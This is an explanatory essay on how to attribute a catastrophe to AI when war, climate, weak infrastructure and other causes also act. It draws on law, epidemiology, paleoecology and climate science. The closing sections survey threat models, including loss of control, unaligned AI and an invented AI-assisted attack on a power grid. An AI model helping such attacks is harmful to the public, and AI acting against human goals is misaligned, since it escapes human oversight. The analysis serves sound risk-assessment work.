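# Attributing a catastrophe to AI when other causes are also at work

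## What does it mean for AI to be one cause among several?

Causal attribution means working out what part a factor played in bringing about an outcome. Catastrophes seldom have a single cause. War, disease, weak institutions, failing infrastructure and human error may all be at work alongside an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and each can change how much harm the others do. Anyone building a threat model, a systematic account of the steps by which AI could lead to a given harm, has to state what AI would add to existing dangers. In a post-hoc analysis, done after a harm has occurred, investigators have to state what AI contributed to it.

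### A blackout with several causes

In an invented case, a city is on the fifth day of a heatwave, and its demand for electricity is close to the most its grid can carry. For years the utility has put off replacing two aging transformers. That afternoon a small criminal group breaks into the utility's control network, using an AI system to find a flaw and write the code to exploit it, and opens the breakers at one large substation. The rest of the grid takes on its load, the two old transformers overheat and fail, and the city loses power for three days. Two hundred people die, most of them elderly people whose apartments become too hot to survive in.

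A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have occurred. Identifying one requires a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if one thing had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the but-for test as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in criminal law and tort, the law of civil wrongs. A sufficient cause is enough, in the circumstances, to produce the harm by itself. Engineers would need to examine the grid to determine whether the attack was either kind of cause.

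| What the engineers find | Would the blackout have happened without the attack? | How the causes relate |
|---|---|---|
| The grid could have withstood any two of the three pressures (heat, poor maintenance, attack) | No | Joint causes: each is a but-for cause and none is sufficient |
| Any two of the three pressures were enough | Yes | No single pressure was necessary |
| The attack was enough by itself, the heat was enough by itself, and both struck at the same moment | Yes | Overdetermination: two causes were each enough, so removing one changes nothing |
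| The attack was enough by itself, and the heat would have brought the grid down two hours later | Yes, but later | Preemption: the attack got there before the other cause could act |

The but-for test works well in the top row and badly in the others. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the standard example of overdetermination: two huntsmen independently shoot a third person at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Applied strictly, the test implies that neither huntsman caused the death. With preemption, the answer depends on how one describes the harm. A blackout would have happened that day anyway, but not at three o'clock, and any deaths in the two hours that followed would not have happened.

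Some legal theorists therefore prefer a looser test, which counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. They call such a factor a NESS condition. If any two of the three pressures were enough, then heat and the attack were sufficient together, and the attack counts as a cause because heat alone would not have been enough. To apply the test, an investigator needs reliable generalizations about which conditions suffice for what, and critics argue that these hardly exist outside inorganic physical processes. Engineers can calculate when a transformer will overheat, but nobody can calculate in the same way whether the criminals would have gone ahead without the AI system's help, because advice and assistance can influence a decision without anyone being able to show that they changed its outcome.

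The number of deaths raises a further problem. Suppose the heatwave would have killed 20 people with the power on, and a three-day blackout in mild weather would have killed 5. The separate effects add up to 25 deaths, but 200 people died. The other 175 deaths come from an interaction, a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. An interaction is usually called synergy when the joint effect is larger, as it is here. Those 175 people would have lived if either the heat or the blackout had been absent, so it is doubtful that any formula can divide their deaths between the two.

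The attack was also the trigger, the event that set off the blackout at that hour. The old transformers were a prior vulnerability, a weakness that did no harm until something put a load on it. These terms distinguish the causes by timing, not importance. The lights went out that afternoon because of the attack, but the loss of one substation blacked out the whole city because of the old transformers. A vulnerability also does not excuse whoever exploits it. Under the common law's "thin-skulled man" rule, an attacker is liable even for harm that would not have occurred without the victim's highly unusual preexisting condition. AI could instead have been part of the vulnerability, for example if the utility had used an AI scheduling system that cut its reserve capacity too far. The trigger might then have been a falling tree.

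### "Caused", "made worse" and "made more likely"

After such a blackout, people might say that AI caused it, made it worse, or made it more likely. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

"AI caused it" is a claim about this particular blackout. In the simplest case, it requires evidence that the group could not or would not have brought down the grid without the AI system, and that the heat would not have done so anyway. Proof that the attackers used AI is not enough. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that "Smith drove at sixty miles an hour in a built-up area" may bear on what caused a collision while "Smith drove a Mercedes" may not, even though both describe the same drive. Similarly, the use of AI may bear on what caused the blackout if the system supplied a working attack that the group had no other way of writing, but may not if it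 tidied up code that the group had already finished.

"AI made it worse" means that some blackout would have happened anyway, but AI increased the harm. This claim requires a baseline, which is what would have happened without AI. With ordinary hacking tools, the group might have opened two breakers instead of twelve, and the power might have been back by evening. AI accounts only for the difference between that attack and the actual one. If the baseline were a world with no attack, AI would appear to account for everything the group did.

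"AI made it more likely" is a claim about probability, and the evidence for it comes from many cases or from trials that compare people with and without the system. It can be true even if these particular attackers never used an AI system. AI can also cause a harm that it makes less likely overall. Suppose a utility installs an AI controller that halves the yearly number of blackouts, and one summer the controller misreads a sensor and blacks out a city. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American law does not treat an act that lowered the probability of a harm as a cause of that harm, even if the harm would not have happened without the act. An engineer trying to prevent the next blackout would still list the controller as a cause.

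That difference between the lawyer and the engineer is a reason to separate causation from blame and liability. In law, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible for it. An employer may have to pay for harm that an employee did, and a person who did cause harm may owe nothing because the law neither forbids the conduct nor attaches liability to it. Only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can bear legal responsibility, so "AI caused it" leaves open whether the developer, the attackers or the utility should answer for the deaths. Moral blame depends on other things, such as what each of them knew and intended, so the heatwave bears none even though it was as much a cause as any of them.

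### The forward question and the backward question

Threat modeling means working out the possible effects of a cause, while post-hoc analysis means tracing an effect back to its causes. Dawid and Musio (2021) argue in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* that these tasks differ in logic and need different tools.

Their example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a drug made by Pfizer, had given them type 2 diabetes. The women had to establish general causation (can Lipitor cause diabetes?) and then specific causation (did it cause diabetes in these women?). The court held that they had not established general causation for the three lower doses, though it was willing to consider the question for the highest. It found specific causation unproven in both of the individual cases selected for closer attention. For the blackout, the corresponding questions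 are whether AI can help a small group take down a power grid and whether it did so here, and answering yes to the first does not settle the second.

The backward question, whether one event caused another, is harder than forecasting because an investigator may know every event and still be unsure of the answer. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates this with Ann, who is deciding whether to take an aspirin. In a trial, 30% of people who took it recovered, against 12% of those who did not. Those figures are all Ann needs to decide. Once she has taken the aspirin and recovered, though, they do not settle whether the aspirin was the reason, because they fit two possibilities equally well. Suppose 100 people like her take aspirin and 30 recover, while 12 would have recovered without it. If those 12 are all among the 30, aspirin made the difference for 18 of the 30, or 60%. But if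 aspirin also prevents some people from recovering, the 12 could all be among the 70 who stayed ill, in which case aspirin made the difference for all 30.

Even detailed records can leave it unclear whether an AI system caused a catastrophe. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) considers a causal chain with complete experimental evidence on every link, where each step turned out as a positive effect would predict. Even then, the range of possible values for the probability of causation can remain wide. Computer logs could show an investigator whether the AI system wrote the attack code, which is valuable to know, but not what the group would have done without the system. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) traces this warning to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who remarked in 1843 that it is generally much easier to learn what a cause will do than what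 caused a given effect.

### Two suspects for a mass extinction

Paleoecologists, who study past ecosystems, have argued for decades over why most of the world's largest land animals died out over roughly the last 50,000 years. Researchers suspect both humans and climate change. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* (Prates and Perez, 2021) observes that the losses in the Americas came at nearly the same time as major climatic change and the first influx of people. The record also has large gaps. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (Stewart, Peters and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of Australia's extinct species of megafauna (large animals, usually those of 45 kg or more) have no dates at all. And nobody can rerun the end of the ice age without human hunters. Investigators of an AI catastrophe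 could face all of these difficulties, so the methods that paleoecologists have tried are worth knowing. The main limit of the comparison is that paleoecologists can compare more than a hundred extinctions across several continents and many islands, while a global AI catastrophe might happen only once.

The losses were heaviest among the biggest animals. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) report in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a ton or more survived. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and saber-toothed cats disappeared, as did giant flightless birds and tortoises. Most of the extinctions in Australia and New Guinea date from 60,000 to 40,000 years ago. In the Americas they began roughly 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and in Eurasia they were spread over a much longer period. Large animals survived later on many islands,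 until about 1,000 years ago in Madagascar and about 600 years ago in New Zealand.

Until the 1960s, researchers generally attributed the North American megafauna extinctions to the warming at the end of the ice age (Nagaoka et al., 2018, *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research*). Then radiocarbon dating showed that people and these animals had lived on the continent at the same time. In *Africa and Pleistocene Overkill* (1966) and later work, the American geoscientist Paul Martin proposed that human hunters had driven the megafauna to extinction as they spread around the globe. This view, now known as the overkill hypothesis, began the modern debate. It has a "blitzkrieg" version, in which the killing took centuries or less, and a "sitzkrieg" version, which adds fire, fragmented habitat and disease to the hunting.

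Grayson and Meltzer (2003), in *A requiem for North American overkill*, objected that the evidence of hunting was missing. North America had lost some 35 genera (groups of closely related species), and they accepted kill sites for only two, mammoth and mastodon, at 14 places. Only 15 of the 35 were known to have survived past 12,000 radiocarbon years ago, close to the time of the hunters Martin blamed. Martin answered that the killing had happened too fast to leave much trace. He may be right, but even if overkill would have left no kill sites, their absence is not evidence that it happened.

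Advocates of the climate explanation point to shrinking habitats, drought and changes in vegetation as the ice sheets grew and retreated. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (2021) reports this correlation for North America. Grayson and Meltzer add local evidence from France, where people had eaten reindeer for tens of thousands of years, yet the reindeer vanished only when the ice age ended. The main problem with this explanation is that earlier ice ages brought climate swings at least as severe. Svenning and colleagues stress that the animals survived those without a comparable wave of losses, and they find little support for climate as a major cause.

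Under the combined explanation, climate change and humans both contributed to the megafauna extinctions. Some researchers hold that the two causes interacted, with human activity amplifying the stress of a changing climate. Others hold that climate left populations vulnerable and already in decline, and that hunting then triggered their extinction. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (2018) argues for a combination in North America, and Raia, Castiglione and colleagues (2026), in *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, describe the human contribution worldwide as synergistic.

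Sixty years of research have not produced agreement on what caused the extinctions. When Stewart and colleagues reviewed 360 papers, 23% named humans as the main cause, 23% named climate and 20% proposed a mixture, while a third named no main cause. Papers in ecology journals tended to favor humans and those in Quaternary science (the study of the last 2.6 million years) climate, while most archaeology papers did not favor either. Better models have not resolved the disagreement. *Destructive by nature?* (2025) cites two recent and sophisticated modeling studies, one of which points to climate and the other to humans. Most current work accepts that people played at least some part, so much of the remaining argument is over whether climate change was also a but-for cause, and for which species.

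## Can a share of a catastrophe be assigned to AI?

Calling humans or climate the "main" cause of the megafauna extinctions assumes that one cause can contribute more than another. After a catastrophe involving AI, people are likely to ask how much AI contributed, and they will probably want a percentage. The several ways to calculate one give different answers even when everyone agrees on the facts.

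In a hypothetical example, the chance of a global catastrophe in a given decade depends on whether advanced AI is widely used and whether there is a major war. The war stands for any stressor other than AI, meaning a pressure that raises the chance or severity of a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe in a decade | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 3% |
| AI | 2% | 12% |

In a decade with both AI and war, the risk is 12%. Of those 12 percentage points, 1 is the baseline risk with neither cause, AI alone adds 1, and war alone adds 2. The other 8 are the interaction, which exists only in decades that have both. Perhaps war leads governments to give AI systems control of weapons before anyone has tested the systems properly.

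Without AI, the risk in a wartime decade would be 3% instead of 12%, a reduction of 75%. Without war, the risk in a decade with AI would be 2%, a reduction of 83%. Each of these percentages is an attributable fraction, the proportion by which a risk would fall if one cause were absent and the others stayed. They add up to 158% because the 8 points of interaction disappear if either cause does, so both fractions include them. Removing AI would cut the risk by 9 points and removing war would cut it by 10, which makes 19, but removing both would cut it by only 11 points, or 92%.

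### Rothman's causal pies

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, are used to such sums. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer similar to those in the table above. The rate is 1 case per 100,000 person-years for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. Among those who do both, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to drinking.

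Kenneth Rothman's sufficient-component model accounts for this. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Epidemiologists usually draw the set as a pie with the components as slices. One disease can have several different pies, and the same slice can appear in more than one. If any slice is missing, that pie does not produce the disease. The NESS test in law has the same structure.

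Two components interact if they belong to the same causal pie, even if they act many years apart. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose head injury permanently upsets their balance, and who years later slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The fracture required both the injury and the ice, so it is fully attributable to each.

To apply the model to AI, imagine 100 decades that all have both AI and war, with a catastrophe in 12 of them. On the simplest reading, one of these catastrophes needed neither cause, one needed only AI, two needed only war, and eight needed both. Similarly, an animal population might survive hunting or a harsher climate alone but not both together. Removing AI would prevent 1 + 8 = 9 catastrophes, and removing war would prevent 2 + 8 = 10.

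A single case can be attributed to each of the causes it needed, so the sum of the fractions attributable to different causes has no upper limit. If every catastrophe needed the same five conditions, each condition would have an attributable fraction of 100%, and the sum would be 500%. Rothman and Greenland recall a dispute from the 1970s over an unpublished paper by scientists at the US National Institutes of Health, who proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. The 40% may have been too high, but this was a bad argument against it, since one case of cancer can be due to both smoking and asbestos. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to argue that war, disease and weak institutions explain most of the danger and so leave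 little to attribute to AI.

The four percentages do not fully determine the pies. Suppose that in one of the 100 decades AI and war were each enough alone (overdetermination). Then one catastrophe needed neither cause, one needed only war, one would have followed from either, and nine needed both. This reading fits every cell of the table just as well. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe an analysis that found 16 possible ways for an individual to respond to two such causes, so the ambiguity grows if a cause can also protect against catastrophe. Removing AI prevents nine catastrophes on both readings, but the number that needed AI and war together differs.

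### Does the interaction depend on the scale?

Whether two causes interact depends on how we would expect their effects to combine without interaction. If the effects add, AI raises the 1% baseline by 1 percentage point and war raises it by 2, so the risk in a decade with both should be 1 + 1 + 2 = 4%. If they multiply, AI doubles the baseline and war triples it, so the risk should be 1 × 2 × 3 = 6%. The 12% figure is higher than both predictions, so there is synergy on either scale. If the figure were 5%, there would be synergy on the additive scale but antagonism, the opposite, on the multiplicative scale.

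The cancer rates show how this can mislead. They fit a multiplicative model, since 1 × 3 × 4 = 12, so a researcher who used one would report no interaction between smoking and drinking. But adding the separate effects to the baseline predicts only 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 cases, so those effects can't account for half of the 12. This is why Pearce and Greenland stress the difference between causal interaction, in which some cases need both factors, and statistical interaction, which only means that a model needs an extra term to fit the data.

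The additive scale is the useful one for prevention because it counts the catastrophes that would not happen. Bales (2025) also uses it in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* when claiming that AI's various harms amplify one another. Anyone who calls two dangers "synergistic" in a threat model should give the scale, because the word alone could mean a joint risk above 4% or above 6%.

### Sharing out the interaction

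People who want shares that add up to the total have to divide the 8 points between AI and war. The best-known rule for this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The rule adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each cause contributes. If AI comes first, it raises the risk from 1% to 2%, which is 1 point. If it comes after war, it raises the risk from 3% to 12%, which is 9 points. Its average is 5 points. War adds 2 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its average is 6. The two shares add up to the full 11-point increase.

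Epidemiologists do the same calculation in reverse, removing causes instead of adding them. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) defines a sequential attributable fraction as the relative change in disease from removing one risk factor after certain others have been removed. In the example, removing AI first cuts the original risk by 75%, and removing war afterward cuts it by a further 17%. In the other order, war accounts for 83% and AI for 8%. The total is 92% in either order, and AI's average share is 42%, or 5 points out of 12. The number of orders grows very quickly as causes are added. Ferguson and colleagues applied the method to ten risk factors for stroke, which have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so they averaged over a random sample.

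The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole effect. A cause that never changes the risk must get nothing. Two causes that make the same difference in every combination must get equal shares. If the risk is split into two parts and each is divided separately, a cause's shares of the parts must add up to its share of the whole. With two causes, these fair-sounding conditions amount to splitting the interaction equally between them. Nothing in the table shows that AI is responsible for exactly 4 of the 8 points. The shares do not depend on which cause came first, who was at fault, or which cause would have been easier to prevent.

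The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose that war breaks out only if there is both an arms race and a border dispute, and that neither affects the risk in any other way. If the analyst lists these two causes in place of war, the Shapley value of each of the three causes is 3⅔ points. AI's share of the 11 points drops from 45% to 33%, although AI does what it did before and removing it still lowers the risk by 9 points.

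Ferguson and colleagues emphasize that causes can also affect one another. A better diet, for example, prevents some strokes directly and others by lowering blood pressure. AI might similarly make war more likely. Suppose the chance of war in a decade is 20% without AI and 40% with it. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 6% with AI and 1.4% without it, so AI's attributable fraction is 77%. An analyst who assumed a 40% chance of war in both worlds would get 70%, because this leaves out the catastrophes that AI causes by making war more likely.

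### Was AI necessary, and was it enough?

An attributable fraction describes a whole class of decades, but investigators have to explain what happened in one of them. Two quantities from the computer scientist Judea Pearl are closer to what they need. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. It defines the probability of sufficiency as the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.

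Let p₁ be the risk with AI and p₀ the risk without it, in decades that have a war. Under two conditions, the formulas are simple:

- probability of necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (12 − 3) / 12 = 75%
- probability of sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) = (12 − 3) / (100 − 3) = 9%

If a catastrophe happens in a decade with both war and AI, it probably would not have happened without AI. But if a wartime decade without AI passes safely, adding AI probably would not have caused a catastrophe.

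The probability of necessity equals the attributable fraction only when both conditions hold. The first is exogeneity, or no confounding, which means the decades with AI do not differ from the decades without it in some other way that affects the risk. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a drug to show what can happen when this condition fails. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 people on the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 people not on it, which suggests that the drug caused only 12.5% of deaths among its users. But among people who were free to choose, 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

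These figures make the drug look even safer, but combined with the trial they show that it killed the man. The trial implies that 28 of 2,000 such people would have died if none had taken the drug. Since 28 died among the 1,000 who did not take it, nobody among the 1,000 users would have died without it. The drug therefore caused both deaths among the users, and the probability of necessity is 100%. People who seek out an AI system to plan an attack may differ just as much from the volunteers in a trial.

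The second condition, called monotonicity or "no prevention", is that AI never prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. This is hard to believe, because AI might also detect an outbreak early or block a cyberattack. If AI does prevent some catastrophes, 75% is a lower bound and the true figure could be as high as 100%, just as the figure for Ann's aspirin could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

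*Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) describes an invented cohort in which the attributable fraction is far lower than the share of cases the exposure caused. The exposure causes the disease in 25% of the people exposed to it and prevents it in 20%, so the two effects mostly cancel out. Without the exposure, there would have been only 8.5% fewer cases, which is the attributable fraction, yet 42.4% of the people who fell ill would have stayed well. A regulator who wants fewer cases would look at the 8.5%, but that figure understates how many patients have a legitimate complaint.

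A cause can also be missed when it only changes how soon the harm happens. *How many are affected?* describes a hypothetical woman who develops liver cancer after four years because of a missing gene, and would otherwise have developed it after eight. The missing gene raises her risk over six years but not over 12, because by then she would have developed cancer either way. Likewise, if AI brought a catastrophe forward from the eighth year of a decade to the third, the decade's risk would not change and the attributable fraction would be zero. This is the preemption problem again, and it means a threat model has to specify the period over which risk is measured.

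### How climate scientists treat single events

Climate scientists have faced the same questions about heatwaves and storms. Since the early 2000s, they have applied the attributable fraction to single events, calling it the "fraction of attributable risk". They choose a threshold, such as a temperature, and estimate how likely the weather is to pass it in today's climate (p₁) and in a counterfactual climate without human emissions (p₀). The fraction is 1 − p₀/p₁. The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* estimates that the yearly chance of a temperature above 35 °C at Heathrow, near London, was 4.5% in 1975 and 41.5% in 2025. The fraction is therefore 89% relative to the climate of 1975.

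Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, argue that this fraction can be read as a probability of necessity, because emissions are set from outside the climate model and are unlikely to prevent a heatwave. For the European summer of 2003, they chose illustrative values from the wide ranges in earlier modeling. A summer that hot would come once in 1,250 years without human influence and once in 125 years with it. These values give a probability of necessity of 0.9 and a probability of sufficiency of only 0.0072, which means that emissions were very likely a but-for cause of the heatwave but almost certainly not enough to produce it in that year.

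Hannart and colleagues then ask whether at least one such heatwave would occur over 200 years. If the yearly chances had stayed the same, which they admit is unrealistic, the probability that emissions were necessary and the probability that they were sufficient would both be about 0.8. Emissions look close to sufficient here only because the event is defined more widely. So someone modelling the threat of "a major cyberattack this century" and someone investigating a single attack can reach very different conclusions about whether AI is sufficient without contradicting each other.

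Some climate scientists object that the fraction ignores how a particular event came about. A class of heatwaves defined by temperature includes events with quite different weather behind them, and climate models may represent the rarest weather patterns poorly. According to *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem* (2024), critics have complained since 2011 that the method tends to default to "no human impact" when the data are noisy. In the alternative, called a "storyline", researchers take the weather pattern that actually occurred, simulate it in a cooler world, and measure how much less severe the result is. In one version, they make the model follow the observed winds in both the actual and the cooler climate, and let temperature and moisture vary.

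A storyline can show how much worse emissions made an event, but not how much more likely. If emissions had made that wind pattern rarer, a study that held the winds fixed would miss it. This is one way storylines might exaggerate the effect of emissions, as advocates of the probabilistic method charge. *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change?*, by García-Portela and Maraun, examines that charge. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (2026) treats the two approaches as complementary ends of a spectrum, from fixing nothing about the event to fixing almost everything.

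*The need for multi-method extreme event attribution* (Thompson, Ermis and Athanase, 2026) compares results from different methods for the same events. For the heatwave that broke Canada's temperature record by 4.6 °C in June 2021, a probabilistic study found that warming had made it 150 times more likely, while a study based on weather forecasts found 8 times. Expressed as attributable fractions, these results are 99% and 88%, which hides most of the disagreement. Estimates of the added heat ranged from 0.8 to 2 °C, partly because the studies used different baselines. For Storm Boris, which flooded central Europe in September 2024, the probabilistic estimate was 7% more rain, and two methods that fixed the weather pattern gave 7.5% and 9%. These estimates agree well, even though the methods make quite different assumptions. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution*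 (2026) recommends using several methods on the same event for this reason. It reports that confidence is highest for heat and cold and lowest for phenomena such as thunderstorms and tornadoes, which global models simulate badly.

An investigator of an AI catastrophe could build a storyline too. For the blackout, engineers would replace the AI system with ordinary hacking tools and keep everything else the same. The result could support the claim that AI made this blackout worse, but not that AI made blackouts more likely. Climate scientists can also rely on tested models of the atmosphere, while nobody has a comparable model of how criminals or governments behave.

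### Lewontin's objection

In 1974 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, it makes no sense to assign each a share of a single event. If two people lay bricks for a wall, their shares can be measured by counting the bricks each laid, but there is no such measure if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks. Lewontin was criticizing the practice of dividing the variation in a trait between genes and environment. *Diversity and its causes* connects his argument to an earlier attack on the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had attributed differences in IQ between Black and white Americans to genes. The division depends on which genes and environments are common in the population studied, so a result from one population may not hold in another.

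The invented table shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that AI is present in half of all decades, independently of war, and that an analyst divides up the variance, a measure of how much the risk differs between decades. AI accounts for 15% of the variance if war occurs in 10% of decades, 32% if it occurs in half, and 78% if it occurs in 90%, even though the four risks in the table stay the same. Rothman and Greenland make the same point with a kind of chicken that develops yellow shanks only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed will attribute it to diet.

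Later writers have mostly accepted this criticism of variance shares. The philosopher Northcott extends it and proposes a different measure of causal strength. But studying causes separately can still be useful, despite Lewontin's objection. *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* describes a reply by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. He defends the distinction between genes and environment and the value of the norm of reaction, which records how a given genotype turns out in each environment. The four-cell table is a small norm of reaction for catastrophes. In a decade with war, removing AI lowers the risk from 12% to 3%, however common wars are.

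That effect is well defined, but it depends on the conditions and on what "removing AI" means. It is 9 points in wartime and 1 point in peacetime. "Removing AI" could mean that AI was never built, that a particular model was never released, or that safeguards were better. Lewontin's point applies to AI, which has no share of the risk independent of the conditions and the comparison. An analyst can still report what would change if AI were absent, as long as the report states both.

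### Prevention, explanation and compensation

A planner deciding what to prevent needs to know how much removing each cause would lower the risk, averaged over the conditions that may arise. In a decade with both war and AI, removing war helps slightly more than removing AI. But suppose that AI is certain to be in use and war has only a 10% chance, whether or not there is AI. The overall risk is then 3%. Removing AI would lower it to 1.2%, while ruling out war would lower it only to 2%, so removing AI now helps more. The planner can't add the two benefits together, because once AI is gone, ruling out war lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points instead of 1. The cost of each measure matters too, and a cheap measure that removed either cause would also remove all the extra risk from the two acting together.

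The probability of necessity matters most for explaining a catastrophe that has happened, and the probability of sufficiency supplements it. In the example, an investigator could report a 75% chance that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI, an 83% chance that it would not have happened without war, and that most catastrophes of this kind need both. "AI caused 42% of it" would be a poor explanation because 42% is a Shapley value, which does not describe anything that took place.

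Deciding how much each party should pay in compensation requires a judgment about fairness as well as the table of risks. If a court asks only whether each cause more likely than not made the difference, both the AI and the war meet that test. But if the AI developer paid 75% of the loss and those who started the war paid 83%, the victims would receive more than they had lost. A court could use the Shapley value to divide the part of the loss that the two causes added, assigning 45% to the developer and 55% to the others. It could also divide the compensation by fault, or make either party pay in full and recover some of the money from the other.

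## How do threat models combine AI with other dangers?

Real threat models describe routes to catastrophe, because nobody has measured how often catastrophes happen with and without AI, and a table of risks like the one for AI and war would need those figures. Anyone building a threat model has to choose which causes to include, explain how they affect one another, and decide how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe.

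The simplest approach takes one AI danger at a time. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six risks separately, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The basic chain for weapons runs from an AI model with dangerous capabilities, to the release of an agent such as a pathogen, to mass deaths. Chin sets the threshold for a catastrophe at widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Readers can check each step in such a chain, but this one leaves out conditions such as a war or a weak health service, which could make the same release far deadlier.

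### AI as a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls such conditions "existential risk factors". He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or, for example, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) explains that a risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it would not be one itself. A common example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilization but could push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

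AI can be both a direct source of catastrophe and a risk factor that makes other catastrophes more likely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at one in ten over the coming century. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that much weaker AI, which already existed in 2022 or which developers had a clear path to building, could be a risk factor for other catastrophes as well as for one caused by unaligned AI. Arrows in their graph run from this near-term AI to its effects on cybersecurity, social media, and relations between states, companies and citizens, and from those effects to dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and unaligned AI.

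One threat model begins with a dangerous virus that AI had no part in creating. Social media companies use AI to choose the posts that hold people's attention, which favors emotional and misleading material. Trust in health authorities falls, so fewer people wear masks, stay in quarantine or get vaccinated. Politicians from polarized parties can't agree on a response, and more people die. AI's contribution is the difference between this outbreak and the same outbreak without AI-ranked posts. That difference is hard to estimate because false rumors about vaccines are much older than social media, and some would have spread anyway.

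The graph shows which routes Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen consider possible but not how strong each effect is, so a factor with one strong effect could matter more than a factor with five weak ones. In their count, tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk, while AI surveillance affects only one, the emergence of a stable repressive regime. They tentatively conclude that tension between states deserves more research, but they call such comparisons speculative.

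In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) put AI into a wider framework with four parts. A hazard is an event or process that could directly cause harm. A vulnerability is a feature of society that determines how much damage a hazard does. Amplification is the process by which the damage grows beyond the direct impact. Latent risk is risk that lies dormant until conditions change. As a rough guide, they suggest counting the death of 10% of humanity, now more than 800 million people, as a global catastrophe.

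Advanced AI may be a hazard, and it adds a vulnerability if farms come to rely on it, since most people already depend on industrial agriculture for food. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all fall. Similarly, an AI system that coordinates many power grids could prevent small blackouts but make a very large one more likely.

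### AI harms that worsen one another

In the pandemic example, AI worsens a danger that arose without it. Other work, such as Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), focuses on harms that AI itself produces. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence (an AI that surpasses human intelligence). On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In the blackout example, the aging transformers would correspond to the weakened society and the attack to the trigger.

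Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with "the perfect storm MISTER", a hypothetical scenario set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI trading systems have made markets unstable, and fabricated videos have left people unsure what to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots break out, and distrust hampers efforts to restore order. Errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

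Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to explain why society might not survive these harms together, even if it could survive any one of them alone. Economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest, and feedback can amplify it.

Bales breaks a similar argument into three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm will be enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. The model is conditional on Bales's assumptions that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that nobody builds an AI agent with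 insatiable goals.

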